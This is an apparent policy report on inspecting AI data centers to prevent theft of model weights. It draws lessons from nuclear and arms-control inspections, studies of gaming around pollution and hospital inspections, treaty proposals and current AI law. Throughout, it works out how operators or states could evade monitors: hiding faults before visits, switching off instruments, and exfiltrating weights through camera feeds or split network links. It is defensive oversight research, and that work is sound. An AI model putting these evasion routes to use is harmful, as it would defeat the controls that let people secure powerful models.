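Managed access lets the host limit what inspectors see as long as they can still do their job. At an enrichment plant, the operator can cover equipment with curtains, lead inspectors along a fixed route, or hide instrument displays that would reveal how the process runs. Inspectors don't need to look inside a centrifuge because they can judge its use from the pipes around it. Reference photographs stay at the plant in a locked container that the IAEA and the national authorities have both sealed, so neither can open it without the other noticing.

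A country that wants managed access under these rules must say in advance what it will restrict and why. If the restrictions keep inspectors from reaching a conclusion, the inspectors can return after the two sides have clarified the limits, and the dispute may go to the IAEA's governing board.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has similar rules for when one member demands an inspection of another. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists, and it may ask inspectors to enter only some buildings, which the inspectors choose. If the host refuses full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way.

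Some of these measures would suit an AI facility. Inspectors could choose which racks to open, and a test of the outbound limit could show only whether the speed was below the cap. But logging off computers would defeat much of the purpose, because inspectors come partly to read settings such as the firewall's. A company employee could instead open an agreed list of settings while the inspector watches, with model names replaced by codes.

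Shielding also conflicts with surprise visits. An operator that needs four hours to cover its secrets will demand four hours' notice, and it could use that time to remove a cable. Durst and colleagues advise designers to build plants that inspectors can visit at short notice without seeing anything secret. The centrifuges' casings, for example, permanently hide the parts inside. A data center could likewise keep screens with research results out of the corridors that inspectors use, and label its racks with numbers instead of project names.

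### The chance of catching a lapse

Suppose inspectors visit for one day in each 91-day quarter, on a date the operator can't predict. A ten-day security lapse during the quarter has a 10/91 chance, or about 11 percent, of overlapping with the visit. A three-day visit raises this only to 12/91, or 13 percent. If the operator has a separate ten-day lapse every quarter, inspectors making one-day visits have a 37 percent chance of seeing at least one in a year.

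Adding visits raises the chance of detecting a lapse slowly. Inspectors would need about six randomly timed visits a quarter for an even chance of seeing a ten-day lapse, and about 26 for a 95 percent chance. Twenty-six visits a quarter is one every three and a half days, at which point it would make as much sense to station inspectors at the site permanently.

If the inspection body promises exactly one visit per quarter, the operator also knows after each visit that nobody will return until the next quarter starts. On average, this gives it about six weeks without risk of a visit. The inspection body can avoid this by deciding at random each morning whether to visit, with a 1-in-91 chance. A ten-day lapse then has a 10.5 percent chance of detection no matter when it starts. However, about 37 percent of quarters will pass without a visit, which politicians may find hard to accept.

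All these figures assume that the lapse is still visible when inspectors arrive. If the operator gets more notice than it needs to hide the lapse, the chance of detection falls to nearly zero, however many visits there are. A lapse that takes three days to hide has an 11 percent chance of being detected with two hours' notice and almost none with a week's.

The useful amount of notice therefore depends on the fault. The times in this table are rough estimates.

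| Fault | Time needed to hide it | Check that could still find it |
|---|---|---|
| Propped door | Seconds | Door sensor records or a camera |
| Unapproved cable at the enclave's boundary | Minutes | A seal or camera on the ports |
| Firewall rule that lets too much through | Minutes | A change log that the operator can't edit |
| Too few guards at night | Hours | A visit with less than two hours' notice, or payroll records |
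| Broken camera on the fence | Days | A short-notice visit, or repair tickets |
| Guards who can't do their job | Weeks or months | An announced visit with a practical trial |
| Wall that stops at the suspended ceiling | Months | An announced visit |

An inspection body can therefore announce its checks of walls and staff training, and ask the operator to have the right people and drawings ready. It should reserve unannounced visits for checking staffing and looking for broken equipment.

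Even an unannounced visit would be too slow to catch the cable still plugged in, because inspectors have to show identification at the gate, hand over their phones and wait for an escort, while someone in the server hall can unplug it in about a minute. The effective notice for faults like this is always longer than the time needed to hide them, so only a record kept between visits can reveal them.

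### Losing continuity of knowledge in Iran

Seals and cameras provide an unbroken record called continuity of knowledge. Durst and colleagues note that accidental damage to a seal is enough to break this record for a cylinder of uranium. Inspectors then have to check the cylinder again. An operator may remove a seal to use the cylinder, but only after warning the IAEA and leaving it time to object. AI facilities would need a similar rule, since staff would have to open sealed racks to replace failed parts.

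Iran's case is much worse because the inspectors' record was interrupted for much of a national program. Iran reduced inspectors' access in 2021 and removed IAEA cameras in 2022. IAEA head Rafael Grossi warned for months about the effects. In March 2023 he announced that Iran had made concrete promises of more transparency, including 50 percent more inspections at Fordow. Within hours, a spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organization contradicted him, according to The Iran Primer's *Iran (Again) Promises Access to IAEA Inspectors*.

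Even if Iran had put every camera back, the new recordings would not have covered the months without them. Inspectors would have had to reconstruct what happened in that time from Iran's own records, which the cameras were meant to check.

After military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA lost most of its remaining oversight there. By early September it had received no accounting reports on any nuclear facility in Iran since the attacks, though it had inspected the Bushehr power plant in late August. The IAEA (2025) warned that the longer it could not verify Iran's stocks, the greater the risk that it could not give assurances about them. In a letter of January 29, 2026, it told Iran that without declarations and access it could not conclude that no declared material had been diverted (IAEA, 2026). Iran replied that the attacks and continuing threats made normal inspections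 legally untenable.

By late February 2026, inspectors had returned at least once to each of Iran's undamaged facilities, except for a power plant under construction, according to CFJC Today's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Inspectors could not establish from these visits what had happened to the uranium at the damaged sites. They had never seen Iran's fourth declared enrichment plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan* (2026). The IAEA relied on satellite images of the damaged Natanz plant, according to NucNet.

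If Iran readmits inspectors to all its sites, they can at least weigh the uranium and compare the total with the last verified figure. A large shortfall would show that material is missing. AI inspectors who return after a gap cannot detect copying this way, because every checkpoint could still be in place while a copy runs in another country.

A license should therefore state in advance what happens if the record has a gap. The inspection body could estimate how much data might have left during the gap. If a camera on a staff entrance fails for three hours but the outbound limiter stays under an intact seal, at most 1.35 gigabytes can have left through a 1 Mbit/s link, though someone may have carried a drive through the door. If the limiter's record has a three-hour gap, an uncapped cable could have carried out the complete model many times over, and the body would have to treat the weights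 as possibly stolen.

### Thirteen years at a missile factory

Inspectors stationed at a site can also maintain continuity of knowledge. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, including the SS-20. A Soviet factory in Votkinsk had assembled SS-20s and was still assembling the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked very similar. The treaty let the United States station up to 30 inspectors there to check that no SS-20s came out. The first 24 arrived on July 2, 1988, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

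The American inspectors watched the gates day and night and patrolled the perimeter, but could not enter the factory. They weighed and measured any railcar large enough to hold a banned missile. An X-ray system called CargoScan then measured the second stage of the missile inside, which was 3.07 meters long in an SS-25 and 2.87 meters in an SS-20. Eight times a year, the inspectors could pick a missile and have its canister opened. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a former rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah.

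The arrangement nearly broke down in March 1990, when a missile left the factory while the two governments were still arguing about how CargoScan, the X-ray system, should operate. Lifflander (2015) calls this a rare low point in carrying out the treaty. The governments agreed on technical changes, and by the end of the month the inspectors were scanning railcars. The monitoring was due to end on May 31, 2001, after the 13 years the treaty allowed, and each side still had 30 people in place that spring, as Interfax's *RF, US Military Observers Hold Last Rotation Under INF Treaty* reported.

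Votkinsk is encouraging for AI in one way. Rival governments let each other's officers live beside sensitive factories for 13 years, partly because the officers never went inside. Resident inspectors at a data center could watch the loading dock, the staff exits and the room where the fibers leave the building, without seeing how the company trains its models. Thirty inspectors working 40 hours a week can fill about seven posts around the clock, before allowing for leave and illness.

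But the inspectors at Votkinsk could ignore vehicles too small to carry a missile. Model weights can fit in a pocket, so resident inspectors at a data center would have to make sure that guards search every person. For network links, the outbound limit partly solves this problem by giving inspectors at the fiber room more time to notice a theft, provided they or their seals are always there to detect any bypass.

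### Air pollution on unmonitored days

Three studies, on air pollution and hospitals, have measured how much organisations change their behavior around inspections. In both fields, researchers could observe thousands of ordinary days.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires counties to keep fine particles in the air below a national limit. To save money, it lets many monitoring sites sample only once every six days, and it publishes the dates a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around 1,193 such sites on monitored and unmonitored days. Particle pollution was 1.6 percent higher on the unmonitored days.

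Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so the schedule itself is the likely cause. Several checks support this. Zou found no gap around sites that sample every day, or around monitors for pollutants without a legal limit. The gap also disappeared at 490 sites after they closed.

The gap also varied widely around the average, from above 7 percent when a county's pollution had exceeded the annual limit in the previous month to almost none when its air had been clean. Local governments seem to have played a part, since on monitored days they were 10 percent more likely to issue warnings asking residents to drive less or save energy.

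Sites that sampled every three days had a gap of less than 0.3 percent, which was not statistically significant. Zou suggests that more frequent monitoring could therefore remove much of the gaming, though some sites on the three-day schedule still showed signs of it. According to EPA figures from 1993, monitoring every day instead of every sixth day roughly doubled the annual cost per site, from $21,000 to about $41,000.

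A party under continuous monitoring may instead be tempted to switch off the instrument, if it can. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors that showed signs of strategic shutdowns. An AI inspection body should therefore check when a camera or traffic counter failed, as well as how often.

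### Hospital deaths during unannounced inspections

The Joint Commission, an accrediting body, makes surprise visits to American hospitals every 18 to 36 months. Hospitals that do badly can lose their accreditation. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared Medicare patients admitted during inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. The study covered 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012, with about 245,000 admissions in inspection weeks and 1.46 million in the comparison weeks.

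Of the patients admitted during inspection weeks, 7.03 percent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent in the surrounding weeks. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers estimated a reduction of 0.12 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 0.01 to 0.22). The drop was larger in major teaching hospitals, from 6.41 to 5.93 percent. To test whether chance could explain the overall result, the researchers shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times. The real drop was larger than 99.5 percent of those from the shuffled dates.

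The researchers found no clear change in the outcomes that inspectors focus on, such as hospital infections. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny* that they suspect doctors and nurses were simply more alert while inspectors were in the building. The effect faded soon after the inspectors left.

An unannounced visit stops staff from preparing in advance, but they know from the first hour that they are being watched, so inspectors still don't see an ordinary week. Guards at a data center would probably also watch their screens more carefully while inspectors were on site.

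### The Danish trial

Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017) directly tested the effect of surprise in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*. Of Denmark's 30 public hospitals, 23 took part. The researchers randomly assigned 12 to unannounced visits and 11 to announced ones. They told every hospital the date of a final meeting with its managers and let it assume that inspectors would come two days before that meeting. Inspectors visited the 12 hospitals in the unannounced group about three months before the expected date.

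Inspectors rated departments on 113 items and produced 16,202 usable ratings. Hospitals fully met the standard in 96.0 percent of ratings on unannounced visits and 96.5 percent on announced ones. The difference was not statistically significant.

Surprise may still make a difference. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.5 points worse on unannounced visits to 1.3 points better, which excludes the five-point gap the researchers designed the trial to find. But inspectors on announced visits found faults in only 3.5 percent of ratings, so a gap of 2.5 points would mean about 70 percent more faults.

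The hospitals with notice also had no formal incentive to prepare, because the results stayed confidential and did not affect accreditation. Some may not have prepared at all, perhaps because many Danish doctors already regarded accreditation as a burden, though Ehlers and colleagues found no evidence of an agreement not to prepare.

Australia, by contrast, made short-notice assessment mandatory for all its hospitals after a trial in 2017, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*. An earlier pilot study in two accreditation programs had indicated that more organisations would fail if inspectors came at short notice, typically about 48 hours.

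### Applying the results to data centers

The three results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Zou and the team of Barnett, Olenski and Jena each compared watched days with unwatched days and found better behavior on the watched days. Ehlers and colleagues compared two groups of hospitals while inspectors were watching both, so any extra alertness caused by the inspectors' presence would have raised both groups' scores and canceled out.

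Incentives differed too. American counties that exceed the pollution limit face costly restrictions, and they can reduce some pollution for a day. The Danish hospitals risked nothing, and many items on their list, such as organisational standards, were probably hard to improve in a few weeks.

An AI company whose license depends on an inspection is more like the American counties. It would have a strong reason to prepare and could correct many faults within hours. The Danish result is therefore a poor argument for giving AI companies long notice. Zou's study also suggests that staging will be worst at companies that expect to fail, so announced visits may be most misleading at the facilities with the weakest security.

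The sizes of these effects cannot be applied to AI facilities, since a 1.6 percent change in pollution is no basis for estimating how many guards a company would add for a visit. All three studies also measured average behavior across many ordinary people doing routine work, whereas a spy on the staff needs to act only once and can wait until the inspectors leave.

Zou's method may be more useful to inspectors than the numbers. Zou could measure the gap because a satellite recorded air pollution every day, including days when the ground monitors were off. Tamper-evident logs could provide the same kind of record at a data center. Inspectors could then compare guards' response times, the number of open doors or traffic on the outbound link during visits with the same measures on all other days.

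Suppose a facility has five alarms a day, and inspectors spend three days there each quarter. After a year they have 60 alarms from visit days and about 1,765 from other days. If guards arrive in time for 95 percent of alarms during visits but only 85 percent otherwise, the gap is more than three times what chance would typically produce. A gap of two percentage points would be too small to detect at one facility in a year, though inspectors might detect it by pooling records from many facilities.

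## Proposals for inspecting AI data centers

Most proposals for inspecting AI data centers also depend on a record that covers every day of the year. Researchers have published at least six since late 2024, and four of them concern treaties between governments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* surveys methods that rivals such as the United States and China could use to check on each other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a complete treaty to stop anyone from building AI far smarter than humans. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check that states follow rules on large AI projects. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used data on 33 arms control treaties to sketch an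 inspection agency for AI.

The other two proposals are not about treaties. Mitch and colleagues outline a US regulator with inspection powers, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that private firms audit the leading AI companies.

| Proposal | What inspectors would do on site | Position on theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Count chips, install cameras, help watch the gates | Harder to check than protection against theft of chips |
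| Scher and colleagues | Approve training runs, monitor chips, visit suspected sites | No article sets a standard for preventing it |
| Baker and colleagues | Fit monitoring devices to chips, interview staff | Verification must not make it easier |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Visit after an anomaly, on request, or routinely at the most important sites | Not discussed |
| Mitch and colleagues | Inspect in person, try to break in | A main reason for the scheme |
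| Brundage and colleagues | Study confidential records, interview staff | Part of one of the four kinds of risk that audits cover |

### Verifying how chips are used

Inspectors enforcing a treaty that limits AI training have to detect any government that trains a forbidden model in secret. They can look for the chips, because training needs thousands of them for months. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would register the chips' serial numbers where available and update the list at least every 90 days.

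The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, one inspector from the United States and one from China would have to be at the facility and approve the run in writing. They would read the training code to check that it uses only methods on an approved list. Cameras, power meters and network sensors would monitor the chips the rest of the time.

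Baker and colleagues rely more on monitoring devices than on visiting inspectors. Security features inside the chips could log what each chip does, network taps could intercept the data that chips exchange, and sensors could measure the power they draw. Analysts would then compare these readings with the work the operator declared. The other three methods are whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence, which need little new technology. States could probably evade the devices until engineers solve several open problems.

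Andersson Sundén and colleagues would start outside the building, with data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud services. An unusual reading could trigger an inspection automatically. They prefer this to waiting for an accusation, because governments tend not to accuse a country that has a powerful ally. The draft treaty's trigger is weaker, because its executive council must agree unanimously to each inspection of a suspected site. The council's first two members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory, although both would keep watching each other with their own intelligence services.

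None of these checks on chips would reveal a theft of weights. Copying 2 terabytes uses hardly any extra electricity and leaves every chip in place, so a facility could pass every check while a stolen copy of its best model runs abroad.

The timing of visits also works better for inspecting chips than for checking weight security. The draft treaty gives a country 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site and allows up to 20 such inspections per country per year. During those 24 hours, officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. Nobody could empty 1,400 racks unnoticed in that time, but someone could remove an unapproved cable in a minute. Exit searches also can't detect weights that have already left over the network.

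### Why a treaty would still depend on weight security

A treaty that restricts what a model may do is hard to enforce unless inspectors know where every copy is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore considers keeping a model's weights permanently in the data center where the developer trained it, or in a few sites. It estimates that this would take one to five years to arrange and probably need continuous monitoring.

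In this situation the host country may be the one stealing the weights. A company applying for a training license normally wants to keep its weights secret, so it has reason to help inspectors find a leak. A government that has promised to keep a model in one building may want a second copy for a secret project, and could order the guards, the security chief and the network staff to help make it. Much of the evidence that inspectors would use at a licensed facility, such as guard rosters and personnel files, is then of little use, because everyone on the roster may be part of the plan.

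The report discusses two ways to make stolen weights less useful. The developer could encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them, but a state might extract the key from a chip. The developer could also split the model so that a small but essential part runs only in a monitored data center. Someone who stole the rest would have an incomplete model, but might be able to train a replacement for the missing part.

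### Tools that serve both aims

Some of the equipment and staff for a chip treaty would also help against theft, but often only after changes.

| Tool | Use against forbidden training | Use against theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count | Finds missing or undeclared chips | Almost none |
| Power meters | Show how hard the chips are working | Almost none |
| Re-running part of a declared training job | Tests whether the declaration was true | None, and it may need another copy of the weights |
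| Cameras on the racks | Show chips or network links being changed | Show a new cable or a removed drive |
| Watched gates | Stop chips from leaving | Stop drives from leaving, if guards search everyone |
| Limits on data rates | Keep groups of chips from training together | Slow down copying, if the limit applies to the whole enclave |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Reveal hidden projects | Reveal broken rules and suspicious colleagues |
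| Attempted break-ins | None | Test the defenses directly |

The treaty proposals rely most on counting chips, which contributes almost nothing to weight security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that fences and cameras are probably enough to stop people from stealing chips, if both sides can monitor them. It suggests that both sides could also watch network traffic in and out of the building to prevent anyone from moving weights improperly, but does not develop the idea.

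Limits on data rates could serve both purposes, but each purpose needs a different limit. The report uses Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, as an example. Meta mostly trained it on groups of 128 accelerators, and each group would have to send about 131 gigabytes per second to keep up with the others. A group that only answers questions needs about 85 kilobytes per second, less than a millionth as much. Capping each group's external link at 1 Mbit/s would let the group answer questions but make joint training impractically slow.

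That cap would be much less effective against a thief. Compressed to one bit per weight, the model would pass through a single 1 Mbit/s link in less than five days. A facility with 100,000 accelerators has about 780 such groups, each with its own link. If every group holds a copy of the model, a thief could take a different piece from each and assemble the full 810 gigabytes in 2.3 hours. How fast the weights could leave the building depends on the outbound limit at the boundary of the Weight Enclave, so an inspector would learn almost nothing about that speed by confirming that every group obeyed its cap.

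Operators would also need to lift the cap to load a new model into a group, which the report suggests allowing about once every 48 hours. At 400 gigabits per second, a full copy of the model could leave the group in 16 seconds, so operators should lift the cap only for incoming data.

### Checks that create more copies

Some methods for checking chip use would make model weight theft easier. Under the draft treaty, inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of a training facility, but the treaty's technical body may ask the host government for checkpoints, including the finished model. Each checkpoint that leaves the facility is one more copy to guard, and the draft says only that the technical body "will maintain robust security practices".

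It is also unclear who could see these checkpoints. One article requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. Under another, governments will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Unless the drafters state that the second rule covers checkpoints, a company's weights could legally reach a rival government. The draft permits testing a checkpoint at the facility where the developer made it, which would be safer.

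Re-running a training job raises a similar problem. Both governments must trust the data center that repeats part of the work, and the operator has to give it the code and usually a checkpoint. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters that both sides can physically secure. Putting such a cluster inside the inspected facility would add less risk than putting it in another country, because the checkpoint would never leave the building.

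### Proposals aimed at theft

Mitch and colleagues propose the inspections closest to what a licensing body would need. In their strictest option, the one with government inspections and break-in attempts, Congress would create an institute within the US Department of Commerce. A company would register its model and assess its own security, and the institute would then assign it to a risk tier. Next, the company would submit a security plan, and the institute would review the plan and then inspect the site. Audits and quarterly risk reports would follow.

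Their two milder compliance schemes use periodic audits by outside firms and regular scans for known flaws, but no government inspections. The study of payment-card scanners suggests that such scans can establish little. A purely American regulator would also avoid the most difficult problem for an international body, because it would send American officials to American companies.

Brundage and colleagues address theft as one part of a broad audit that also covers misuse, unintended AI behavior and wider social harms. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including its hardware and management, because a flaw in one part can undo good work in another. They also want findings to lapse automatically once a key assumption no longer holds. For weight security, an auditor's approval could lapse when the operator re-cables the enclave's boundary or replaces the outbound limiter.

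Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four assurance levels. The first corresponds to current best practice and relies heavily on information from the company. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors get more confidential material and take less on trust. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues judge that neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet, for technical and organisational reasons.

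An inspector who has to rule out theft by a leading state needs something close to the fourth level, since the state may have recruited the people who answer the inspector's questions. Short-notice visits would be part of it, but they can't be enough, because even an auditor who arrives without warning may overlook a cable behind a wall or an alteration inside a chip. An international body's inspectors could not provide this level of assurance today.

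### Inspectors, cameras and instruments as a security risk

An operator can object that inspections bring in strangers, cameras and unfamiliar electronics, all of which its security rules keep out. Researchers who have proposed treaties mostly accept this objection. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the costs of their treaty, and Baker and colleagues warn that unrestrained verification could compromise models, data and code.

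Inspectors can hide a drive, memorize the position of an alarm or identify employees whom an intelligence service might recruit. They may also be easy to tempt. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They say this gap could make it hard to recruit inspectors, but it is also a security problem because a foreign service could offer an inspector several years' pay for a small favor, and a company could offer a lenient inspector a job.

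A camera that sends live video to the inspectors' headquarters is a data link out of the building. At 4 megabits per second, it is four times as fast as an outbound limit of 1 megabit per second. If someone inside managed to feed data into the camera, the link could carry out a 2-terabyte model compressed to 125 gigabytes in about three days. The operator would have approved the link, and the operator's guards would be used to seeing it busy.

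Some instruments pose a much greater risk of weight theft than others. A power meter that reports a 16-bit number every second would take about 2,000 years to send the same 125 gigabytes. A network tap is far more dangerous because the traffic it intercepts during training includes updates to the weights. A tap that secretly stored or forwarded this traffic would be very effective for stealing them. Operators should therefore be much more willing to accept the meter than the tap.

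Even testing the outbound limit carries some risk, because the inspectors' program, meant to send random numbers, could send weights instead. The operator can record everything that leaves and compare it with the original file afterwards, or run the test while the machine holds no weights.

Weight security inspectors have an advantage over inspectors who check chip use because they can judge doors, cables, guards and access logs without reading the training code or data. But they learn where the defenses are weak, which may be just as valuable to a thief. An inspection body could give its detailed findings only to the operator at first and tell member governments once the operator has fixed the problems. The governments would have to accept that they might not know about a serious weakness for some weeks.

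### Safeguards and the evidence they cost

Escorts are the simplest safeguard. They do little to hinder inspections of walls or doors, although the operator learns which doors interest the inspectors. They hinder interviews with staff far more. In the earlier badge-sharing example, 30 private interviews had about a 45 percent chance of revealing the practice. If an escort's presence means that only one in 50 employees who know about the practice would admit it, rather than one in five, the chance falls to about 6 percent. The draft treaty would let a researcher's own government oversee such interviews, at least for checks on banned research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* prefers neutral locations with guarantees of privacy, which would preserve much more of the evidence.

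Both sides can also check the equipment. They could buy ten identical cameras, install one chosen at random and take the other nine apart. If the inspection body had secretly altered one camera, there would be a 90 percent chance that it was among the nine, although the technicians would still have to recognise the change. However, the operator also learns exactly what the equipment can detect. That knowledge helps anyone with a device to hide, as it probably helped the designers of the Moscow typewriter bugs. Joint checking also takes time, and inspectors may end up with older instruments than they would have chosen.

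Keeping data on site protects the operator against a careless or dishonest inspector. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material only to part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. But inspectors then have only a few days to study the records, and staff at headquarters can't check the work or compare one facility with another. The NSA, for example, needed its own laboratory to find the typewriter bugs.

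Inspectors can partly make up for this loss by taking home a cryptographic fingerprint of each log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the log. A thousand 256-bit fingerprints take up 32 kilobytes, far too little to hide a model in. On the next visit, inspectors can confirm that the old logs are unchanged and search them for signs of an attack that nobody knew about the year before. This works only if the license requires the operator to keep the logs.

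A similar compromise is possible for cameras. Full video could stay on site in a container sealed by both sides, while headquarters receives one small picture every ten minutes. At 100 kilobytes per picture, smuggling out 125 gigabytes in the pictures would take about 24 years. But someone could plug in a fast cable, copy the weights and remove the cable between two pictures. Headquarters would learn of it only if inspectors later watched that part of the video.

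Limits on what inspectors may see usually weaken an inspection more than other safeguards do. For example, a device could report only whether the data rate stayed below the cap, or an AI system that both sides trust could read confidential records and summarise them. These methods work well when inspectors know exactly what to ask, but they remove the chance of noticing something unexpected, such as the extra coil on a power switch that led a technician to the first bugged typewriter. Inspectors who receive only a yes-or-no answer would also miss near violations, such as a data rate that rose to 99 percent of the cap every night for a month.

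The draft treaty gives foreign inspectors less physical access to facilities that matter to national security and relies more on automated monitoring there. This may be a reasonable compromise for counting chips, but it is worse for weight security because it would keep inspectors out of the buildings that probably hold the models most worth stealing. It would also give governments a reason to classify ordinary data centers as sensitive.

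As with inspection during construction, these safeguards cost the least before the operator loads any weights. Both sides can also install cameras and seals then without interrupting a training run.

### What the law requires now

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights from unauthorized transfer and how it uses outside parties to assess risks. A developer may not make materially false statements about whether it follows the framework. But the law sets no minimum level of security for weights and does not require anyone to visit a data center.

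SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Under its definition, theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovered that a foreign state had secretly stolen its weights might therefore have no duty under this rule to report the theft.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These duties don't include admitting inspectors. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

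Illinois goes further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor could visit a data center as part of this work, but a duty to arrange an audit does not by itself require a developer to let someone test the doors and cables. If auditors check only whether a company follows its own framework, a company that promises only modest security could pass easily.

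In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can show that they comply. It is more specific about buildings than the other three texts. Companies that sign it agree to restrict physical access to data centers and regularly inspect them for unauthorised people or devices, or to take other measures that achieve the same goal. They carry out these inspections themselves. The code also calls for independent security reviews. The act lets the European Commission examine a model through its programming interfaces or source code, which does not require entering a data center.

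None of the four texts appears to give a government or international inspector the right to enter a data center and test whether someone could steal the weights. An international body would need that right to be written into the national law of every host country, or into a contract that each company signs to get its license.
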